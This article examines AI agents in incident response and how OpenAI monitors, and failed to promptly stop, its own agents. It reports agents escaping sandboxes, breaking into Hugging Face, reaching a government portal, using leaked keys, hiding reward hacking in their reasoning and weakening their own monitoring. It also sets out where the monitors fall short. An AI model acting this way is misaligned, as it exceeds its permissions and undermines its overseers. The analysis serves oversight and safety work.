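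A week earlier, an alarm on another model had looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched every error to the record of where its request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two of the isolated groups of servers. That finding led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another system that Kiro relied on. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done all of this, but not across dozens of accounts in the middle of an incident on a weekend night.

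### When the agent decides whom to wake

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude handles failures in the system that tests code from the company's engineers before release. Claude reads every relevant alert and uses written criteria to decide whether to page an engineer or wait until morning. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens.

In the article's example of such a rule, Claude would page someone if the error rate stayed above 2% for more than five minutes and no known release was under way, and would otherwise make a note in a log. The five-minute condition has the drawback Google warns about, because a service that keeps failing for four minutes at a time would never trigger a page. The exception for releases is riskier. New releases cause many faults, as Knight's did, so this rule could stop Claude from paging anyone when a page is most likely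 to be needed.

An agent that screens alerts can only lower recall, the share of real problems that reach an engineer. If the thresholds catch 95% of real problems and the agent passes on 95% of those, about 90% reach the engineer. Somebody has to check a sample of the alerts the agent dismisses, as in security teams.

*The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that engineers use "acknowledge" to mean both that they have seen an alert and that they are taking charge of the incident. An agent's acknowledgment usually means only that it received the alert. If the paging software treats this as a normal acknowledgment, it stops calling people even though no person knows about the problem.

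A company can avoid this by letting the agent post its findings without stopping the escalation timer. If the agent hasn't produced a diagnosis after, say, ten minutes, the software should page an engineer. The timer also helps if the agent itself fails. Kiro's agent runs on the same command-line tool that customers use, which sends its requests through the servers the team is responsible for. Unless the team has set up a separate route, an outage of those servers would also disable the agent meant to investigate it.

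### How often agents find the cause

Benchmarks are more independent than a company's account of its own agent. Zhao and colleagues report results from two benchmarks. ORCA-bench gives agents 1,079 on-call tasks on a live test system, with access to the code and the monitoring data. Agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases, but that is the top of a range, so we can't infer from it how a typical agent did. Giving agents the source code changed their results on every measure.

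OpenRCA 2.0 has 500 cases and checks each step of the agent's explanation as well as its final answer.

| What the agent got right | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The service where the fault lay | 76.0% |
| The service, with a verified chain of causes | 61.5% |
| The complete set of root causes | 20.7% |

Naming the right service is often enough to page the right team, but not to repair the fault, because an agent that has found one of two causes may fix that one and leave the service broken. The gap between the first two rows suggests that about a fifth of the correct answers came without a sound explanation, which an engineer reading the diagnosis would have trouble noticing.

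Neither benchmark establishes how well agents handle real incidents. Researchers deliberately caused the faults in OpenRCA 2.0, and such faults tend to be cleaner than those that arise on their own. But models improve so quickly that results from early 2026 may understate what current agents can do. The 2025 result on the first OpenRCA, where the best agent solved 11.34% of 335 failures, is now mostly of historical interest. Engineers' scores on the same tasks would provide a useful comparison, since engineers woken at night don't always find every cause either.

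Written procedures seem to make a large difference. Zhao and colleagues cite Flow-of-Action, a 2025 system whose agents located the fault in 64% of cases when they followed standard operating procedures, compared with about 36% when an agent chose its own steps. This supports the Kiro team's decision to put so much work into playbooks.

### What agents are allowed to do

An agent can be very good at diagnosis without permission to change anything. Zhao and colleagues therefore rate what a system may do separately from how well it does it. They classified 22 systems that use language models by the most each did in tests without a person making a new decision.

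| What the system does | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Advises a person, who does everything else | 14 |
| Chooses its own searches but changes nothing | 6 |
| Makes a change after a person approves it | 0 |
| Makes certain kinds of change by itself | 2 |

Nissist, one of the two systems in the last row, follows a troubleshooting guide, carrying out the steps its software supports and leaving the rest to engineers. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The other system, STRATUS, can undo its own changes, but its developers tested it only on benchmarks. No controlled comparison in a live service has measured both recoveries and new damage for either system.

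Narya, the only system in the survey with that kind of evidence, doesn't use a language model. It predicts failures in virtual machines and chooses from a small set of preventive actions. Its developers measured the results over 15 months, which was much easier with so few possible actions.

The survey leaves out products known only from marketing, so companies may already be giving agents more authority than the table suggests. In TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, Komodor's co-founder says the agent the company sells solves about 30% of cases by itself and only informs a person afterwards. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that turn an alert into a proposed code change without routine human help. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) compares eight commercial platforms using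 the vendors' documentation, and finds that those with the most complete automatic repair, from Databricks and ServiceNow, depend on running most of the customer's systems. Databricks' agent tests a repair on copied data first, but still waits for a user's approval before applying it.

Some customers are more cautious. Junghun Kim, an engineer at the video game company Krafton, says in TechTarget's *Datadog shops* that AI can still misjudge an incident, and that letting it take actions that are hard to reverse is too risky. Krafton uses agents only to help its engineers. Without letting them change anything, it has cut its average repair time from 53.5 to 10.3 minutes, which Kim credits to better organization of the response, not "AI magic".

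### The Cost Explorer outage

Amazon had trouble with Kiro eight months before Somarouthu's account. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was down for 13 hours in mid-December. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* sets out both sides. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervening, and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

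Amazon blamed "user error" and a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

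The newspaper's sources also said AI tools had been involved in a second disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

Both accounts of the December outage could be true. If an environment was deleted, Amazon's account explains how that was possible, since overly broad permissions allow any tool to do it, and the newspaper's explains why somebody or something chose to. Most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a smaller problem.

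Amazon's explanation is more useful for preventing the next outage, though, because a company can restrict permissions more reliably than it can improve an agent's judgment. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Involving a second person is better than relying on whoever started the agent to approve its actions. The read-only accounts that the Kiro team later described are even stricter.

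If every request to Cost Explorer in that region failed for 13 hours, the outage used 18 times the monthly error budget of a service with a 99.9% objective. An agent would have to prevent an hour of downtime in each of 13 other incidents to make up for it.

### Should agents be the first to respond?

The engineer Boris Tane argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026) that AI agents should answer alerts before engineers do. He says companies set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers. With agents answering, a company could run thousands of checks where it now runs 50, and notice a gradual 3% rise in response times before customers complain. The agent would investigate every alert, propose a repair as a code change, and page a person only when it was stuck. Tane is building a company, Polylane, on this idea.

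The cost rule for alerts supports part of his argument. If an agent's check costs $0.10 and an analyst's costs $10, an alert can be a hundred times less likely to be real and still be worth an agent's check.

However, each page that the agent passes on still takes as much of an engineer's time as before. Suppose the extra checks produce 10,000 weak signals a day, nearly all harmless, and the agent wrongly pages an engineer for 1% of them. The engineers would get about 100 false pages a day. Google's limit of two incidents per shift allows four a day across two shifts, so even with no real incidents, the agent's error rate could be no higher than 0.04%.

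Tane suggests a trial that any team can run. An agent posts its view of the team's noisiest alert before an engineer looks at it, and after two weeks the team counts how often the engineers concluded anything that the agent hadn't. This is an easy way to start, but it would probably make the agent look better than it is. If the alert fires 20 times a day and one in 500 is real, there is a 57% chance of no real problem in two weeks, and an agent that calls everything harmless would then get a perfect score. The agent's answer could also influence the engineers, who read it before giving their own. A fairer trial would hide the agent's answer until the engineer had written one, and include some old incidents with known causes.

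Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied to Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but worries about the complex one they can't fix. Tane expects an agent in that position to page a person, but Hochstein expects it to try a repair that makes things worse, perhaps several times, before anyone gets involved. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done to the system since, possibly while the agents were still making changes.

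He argues that agents are themselves very complex software and are harder for people to predict than a colleague. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke through security controls to reach their goals. He expects agents' behavior to become harder to anticipate as the models improve.

Knight's staff spread the fault to seven working servers when they tried to repair it. An agent following a standard playbook might well have done the same thing faster.

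Tane and Hochstein could both be right, because Tane is mainly describing ordinary incidents and Hochstein rare ones. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year that engineers fix in an hour each, for a total of 100 hours of downtime. Agents fix 95 of them in ten minutes each, or about 16 hours in total, but make the other five worse. The company still has less downtime overall unless those five last more than about 17 hours each on average. That tradeoff might be good for an online shop, but it would be terrible for a company like Knight, which was ruined by 45 minutes of faulty trading.

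Hochstein doesn't say how often the predicted problem will occur, so nobody can test the prediction yet, but a company can prepare for it with little work. It can let the agent try one repair and have software check whether the service has recovered. If it hasn't, the software should undo the change, stop the agent, and page a person. Zhao and colleagues recommend similar checks and automatic reversals, and warn that a command can succeed without the service recovering. The engineer who takes over also needs one command that stops all the agents working on the incident, and a list of what they changed.

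### The engineer who takes over

Even if the agent stops in time, the person it calls may be less able to help than before. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about plants such as steelworks and refineries. She argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator the ones they can't automate, so the operator gets the hardest cases with the least practice. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

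On-call work could follow the same pattern. Suppose an engineer is on call one week in four and handles four incidents in each of those weeks, or 52 a year. If an agent resolves 90% of them, the engineer is left with about five a year, all too difficult for the agent. Under Tane's plan, an engineer could be on call as often as Google requires and handle no incidents.

Bainbridge also observed that operators in process plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an engineer who has just woken up doesn't have that time.

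*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested how people take over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, at five levels of help ranging from none to full automation. When the system failed and participants had to decide by themselves, those who had relied on full automation took longer than those who had worked manually. They still knew the basic facts of the situation but understood less of what the facts meant. People who had kept part of the decision lost less understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the answer.

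These results don't transfer directly to on-call work. The participants had been following the task when the automation failed, whereas a paged engineer was asleep or doing something else and would have started with no knowledge of the incident even without an AI agent. A good summary is more useful to that engineer than an alert showing only that errors are rising. The experiment is more worrying for the long run, because an engineer who reads 50 finished diagnoses a year will probably understand the system less well than one who has worked out that many causes.

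A team can keep some of this practice by having engineers diagnose a share of the easy incidents without the agent. This adds some downtime, so it makes sense to choose slow faults that will take days to use up the error budget. Replaying old incidents adds no downtime, but the engineers may remember the answer.

### How a finished diagnosis helps and misleads

A finished diagnosis from an agent saves time because the engineer no longer has to collect the evidence or think of every possible cause. It can also anchor the engineer, who starts from the agent's explanation and looks mainly for signs that it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, makes this anchoring worse.

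Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students operated a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time. Students without the aid missed the same events 3% of the time, although both groups had the same instruments. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

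Students in a simulator have little at stake, but professionals make similar errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled the less experienced radiologists more often, which is another reason to worry about engineers who get less practice.

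Unlike radiologists, engineers can often run another search or reverse a change and see within minutes whether a diagnosis was right. The harm from a wrong diagnosis therefore depends on how long they stick with it.

Suppose an engineer needs 40 minutes to find the cause of an alert without help. With an agent, a correct diagnosis is ready after 15 minutes. If the diagnosis is wrong, the engineer spends time pursuing it and then still needs the full 40 minutes.

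| Share of diagnoses that are right | Average time if the engineer rejects wrong ones at once | Time spent on a wrong diagnosis that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 76% | 25 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 90% | 19 minutes | 210 minutes |

OpenRCA 2.0 reports the 76% rate for naming the right service, and the other numbers are illustrations. At that rate, the agent saves time on average unless each wrong answer delays the engineer by more than about an hour. If the agent were more accurate, each wrong answer could cause a longer delay before the average saving disappeared, but people are also slower to give up on an agent that is nearly always right.

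Engineers also anchor on their own first guesses when no agent is involved. One entry in the log that Claude keeps at Anthropic records that the engineer who built the system made an assumption from a settings file before looking at the measurements. The entry now includes an instruction for Claude to check the data first. An agent that tests several explanations can correct a tired engineer's first guess as easily as it can suggest a wrong one.

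How the agent presents its findings probably matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues recommend separating facts from inferences and showing the evidence against each explanation. They also suggest treating a very short review time as a sign of automation bias. The Kiro agent left two possible causes open, which made it harder for the engineer to simply agree.

Asking several models the same question helps less than it seems to. For difficult judgments, the Kiro team asks models from three companies and collects more evidence when their answers differ. But if all three are given the same incomplete logs, they can produce the same wrong answer. An engineer who first looks at the raw measurements for two minutes has an opinion that doesn't come from the agent.

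## OpenAI, September 2026: an alert acknowledged in minutes and a run stopped hours later

OpenAI uses language models to monitor its AI agents and page staff when a case looks serious. On September 20, 2026, this system detected within minutes that an agent in training had reached an outside service, although the agent was supposed to be cut off from the internet. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours.

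### A model that reviews whole sessions

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on an earlier version of the system, which covered its employees' coding agents. According to AI News, the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. It checked whether the agent had done what the user intended and followed the company's security rules, then assigned a severity level. The review ran in the background, so the agent could keep working.

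SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions in its first five months. About 1,000 of them raised alerts of moderate severity, or one in 20,000 if the total was 20 million. No real session reached the highest level. The alerts averaged six or seven a day, few enough for a small team to read properly. Many came from OpenAI staff provoking bad behavior to test the system, so the number of real cases was lower.

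A low number of alerts is good for the people who read them, but it could also mean that the system misses a lot. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, and cases that are obvious to them are probably obvious to a monitor too. The planted cases are a better test of recall, because the testers know how many there were.

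OpenAI now calls its highest severity level P0. Only P0 alerts page the security team immediately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, so the boundary between P0 and the level below it determines whether the system calls a person at once or lets the alert wait.

That threshold seems lower than the one for the top level in March, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming, in which an agent consistently pursues a hidden aim. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes agents that could not open one another's files, so they put a spreadsheet on a public website to share it. Under its expanded monitoring, OpenAI treats this kind of incident as P0, even though it isn't scheming. The absence of top-level alerts in March is therefore a poor guide to how often the security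 team should expect a page now.

### How a case reaches a person

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI was not running its behavior monitors in that test, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. In August, the company announced stricter isolation and faster alerts. The new alert time is 30 minutes, according to the headline of SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by late October the monitoring covered all internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent, and every test and reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship.

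NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes four stages, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

| Stage | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifiers | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Suspicious activity goes to a reviewing model |
| Reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Suspicious cases go to an investigating agent |
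| Investigating agent | The agent's earlier transcripts and the purpose of its task | It calls a person, or passes sensitive work to the last stage |
| Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents | It decides whether to call a person |

OpenAI set the classifiers to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms, as Anthropic did with the first stage of its classifier in Claude Code. To find out what they miss, it sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity they let through. This sample can reveal a repeated mistake but is very likely to miss a rare one. It has a 5% chance of including any single dangerous act the classifiers overlooked, and a 92% chance of including at least one of 50 such acts. The reviewing model checks OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal Codex sessions directly, without the classifiers filtering them first.

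The reviewing model checks these runs and sessions at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving toward a maximum of 30 minutes between checks. High-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the first flag. In the worst case, a person would hear about a dangerous act about 45 minutes after it happened.

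OpenAI could instead make each agent wait for the monitor to clear it. It doesn't, partly because training would have to pause for every investigation. The other reason is that a model that earns lower rewards whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct. OpenAI says it has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in their rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. It therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a piece of training, and keeps that piece in the training data.

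This is a good reason not to use the monitor as a teacher. But it also means the agent carries on by default, as an online shop does when its error rate rises. The alert protects outsiders only if someone or something then stops the run.

### The timeline of September 20

The agent first reached the outside service at 9:50. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert followed about 12 minutes later, that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes after that, and that staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

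| Event | Time | Minutes since the previous event | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the outside service | 9:50 | – | – |
| P0 alert | 10:02 | 12 | 7% |
| Acknowledgment | 10:05 | 3 | 2% |
| Manual stop | 12:34 | 149 | 91% |

Detection took 12 minutes and acknowledgment took three. The timeline doesn't show when somebody decided to stop the run, so the last 149 minutes cover both the decision and the stopping. Stopping a run by hand probably takes a few minutes at most. If so, nearly all of that time was spent on the decision, or passed before anyone realized there was a decision to make.

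The alert came 12 minutes after the agent's first outside contact, less than half of the 30 minutes that OpenAI had announced in August. A person acknowledged it three minutes later, which is faster than the median first response in incident.io's benchmark for online services. Better monitoring could have ended the run at most 12 minutes sooner if the later steps had still taken as long as they did. If the person who acknowledged the alert had stopped the run at the same moment, it would have ended 15 minutes after the first outside contact instead of 164.

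### Why the run continued

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* reports that the reviewer had acknowledged the alert on Slack, a workplace chat program. Staff were reportedly unsure whether the run should have been stopped.

An automatic stop that fails can be worse than having none. A reviewer who knows that the software halts dangerous runs may see this one still going and conclude that it is less serious. Another may assume that the run has already stopped and start investigating the cause. Nothing published shows that OpenAI's staff made either mistake, but including the run's current status in the alert would prevent both.

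The acknowledgment caused a similar difficulty. It confirmed that somebody had seen the alert, and anyone else who noticed the acknowledgment in the chat could assume that this person was dealing with the problem. Paging software for online services offers an acknowledgment timeout, which would have called people again, though they might have been just as unsure what to do. A better rule would keep the calls going until the software confirms that the run has stopped or a named person records a decision to let it continue.

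OpenAI could also decide in advance to pause every run that raises a P0 alert and investigate afterwards. A mistaken pause leaves expensive computers idle, but a company can usually restart a training run from a saved copy. OpenAI's pause after this incident lasted 11 days, as long as 264 mistaken pauses of an hour each. That comparison understates the disruption from the longer pause, which affected all of OpenAI's most capable models and not just one run.

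This argument depends on P0 alerts being rare. If they came ten times a day and nearly all were false, pausing for each one would make training impractical, and staff would soon look for ways around the rule. OpenAI would then need a higher threshold for pausing a run automatically than for paging a person, just as a security team can check a suspicious file on weaker evidence than it would need to delete it.

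Some of the uncertainty may have come from the alerts themselves. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's later review found errors in how some alerts were interpreted. If an agent had not obtained the information it was seeking, this was taken as a sign that it had failed to get out, even when it had sent requests to outside services. Mediafax does not connect this error to the delay on September 20, but this reasoning could make a reviewer hesitate.

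The same review found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way, and the monitoring had not assigned all of them the severity OpenAI expected. The September alert therefore shows that the system can catch such an incident quickly, but not that it usually does. The monitoring may also have missed another incident. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Transluce AI, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this when the article appeared.

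### How much the delay mattered

The agent seems to have done little harm. Doan reports that it sent at least 20 queries to the outside service, including one for the capital of France.

But nobody could be sure of this at 10:05, and the response would presumably have been just as slow if the agent had been doing something worse. Some harms take much less than 149 minutes, as Knight's 45 minutes of faulty trading showed. An agent with a stolen password could copy or delete a database in that time, and stopping the run afterwards would not undo either.

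Even this response might have been fast enough to stop a slower attack. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. If staff had then taken as long as they did in September, they would have stopped the agents about three hours after the escape and about 27 hours before the breach.

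According to the Tribune, OpenAI believes the warning would have let its staff interrupt the agents "well before" they could access external services. That is plausible, but the replay tested only the alert, not whether anyone would have understood it or whether an automatic stop would have worked. OpenAI also improved the monitors after learning what had happened in July, so they were more likely to catch this incident than an unfamiliar one. Diario TI notes that no one has published an independent validation of the replay.

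### Earlier incidents and a comparison from Britain

OpenAI used to take far longer to notice such behavior. On June 18, one of its agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for health services. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on August 11, while reviewing its models' past activity, and informed the Australian government 30 days after that, according to Mediafax. In another case, an agent looking for revenue figures used access keys that other people had accidentally left public, and OpenAI found out after ten days.

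Twelve minutes is a large improvement on delays like these, although OpenAI may have chosen which cases to publish. Faster detection also makes the remaining delay easier to see. When a company finds an incident after 54 days, the agent has usually finished long ago. A company can interrupt an agent only if it detects the problem quickly, and OpenAI had much less practice at interrupting agents.

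Before the Hugging Face incident, the difficulty came earlier, in recognizing what the first signs meant. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been unauthorized internet access. OpenAI has since said that the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to an incident on July 5. By Kahn's account, the company discovered on July 20, about eight weeks after the first observations, that a swarm of agents was attacking Hugging Face.

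Those observations are easier to interpret now than they were in May. OpenAI says it did not yet understand what the message board meant for containing its agents, and John Allspaw's warning about hindsight in the Knight case applies here too. Still, internet access from a place that is supposed to have none needs little interpretation. A rule that sent every such case to the same people, however important it seemed, would not have required anyone to understand the message board.

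In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated network when the model took two unsanctioned actions outside that network, according to OpenAI. AISI said a possible contributing cause was that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. AISI reportedly contained the incident within about an hour of detecting it, whereas OpenAI stopped its September run 152 minutes after the alert.

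The comparison is rough. AISI's hour runs from when it detected the incident, so it leaves out however long the model had already been active. An evaluator also loses little by ending a test, whereas a developer that stops a major training run interrupts expensive work that many people depend on. Its staff may therefore be more reluctant to act on their own, which is a reason to give them clear permission beforehand.

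### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models after the incident, and said it would never resume training the model involved. It was the company's second training pause in less than three months. Kahn concludes that the improvements made after July were not enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Bloomberg that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a "Band-Aid" and quickly turn training back on. Training resumed on October 1.

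Most of the changes OpenAI has described make an escape less likely. The company added controls at two independent layers, either of which should block the route the agent used. This fits one of the lessons in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which is that controls for preventing, detecting and mitigating threats must be robust and independent of one another. OpenAI also had analysts from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, test its safeguards for three weeks. They found several weaknesses, according to РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*.

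OpenAI also revised its incident response procedures because of the 149-minute delay, Mediafax reports. Some critical alerts can now automatically pause the affected work while staff investigate, according to NDTV Profit. But OpenAI had also expected an automatic stop in September, so the new feature's existence is weak evidence that it will work next time.

OpenAI's later descriptions of the incident emphasize what went well. NDTV Profit's and The Tribune's accounts of its October announcement both include the 15 minutes to the alert and the three minutes to the response, but not the two and a half hours to the stop. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* presents it as an advantage that the team could investigate while the run was still underway, but the staff did not use that time to stop the run.

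Also in October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened their own monitoring. It rated these cases below P0, so the security team was not paged immediately. OpenAI has since instructed the model that reviews Codex's actions to block such attempts. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also plans to require a safety case (a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate) for every category of work, and to automatically terminate any work that falls short.

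That plan gives automatic stops a larger role, so it matters more whether they work. OpenAI could test them the way exchanges test their trading halts. It could plant a harmless violation in a small training run, let the alert go out, and measure how long the run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to break out of its isolated environments. Each attempt that sets off an alert could also test the stop.

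US lawmakers' efforts to make AI systems stoppable have focused mainly on whether a switch exists and who controls it. Stan describes a House bill that would let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down, and a Senate bill that would leave the switch with the companies. In September, OpenAI already had a way to stop the run and the right to use it. An order that California's governor signed two days before the incident comes closer to addressing the problem, because it tells state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

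### When a customer's agent raises the alert

OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for some customers who run its most capable models. It does not routinely send the cases flagged there to its own reviewers, according to NDTV Profit. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. A business can also have alerts sent to its own security team, which must provide someone to respond, an escalation policy and most of the means of stopping a run.

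An alert can carry a marker showing that the system has paused a request. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's technical instructions for these customers, warns that this marker confirms only that the system registered a block, not that the agent has stopped working or that its earlier actions have been reversed. Because the monitoring runs alongside the agent, an action may be complete before it is flagged. A customer whose agent was halfway through a batch of payments would have to check its own records to see which payments had gone out and whether any were still being sent.
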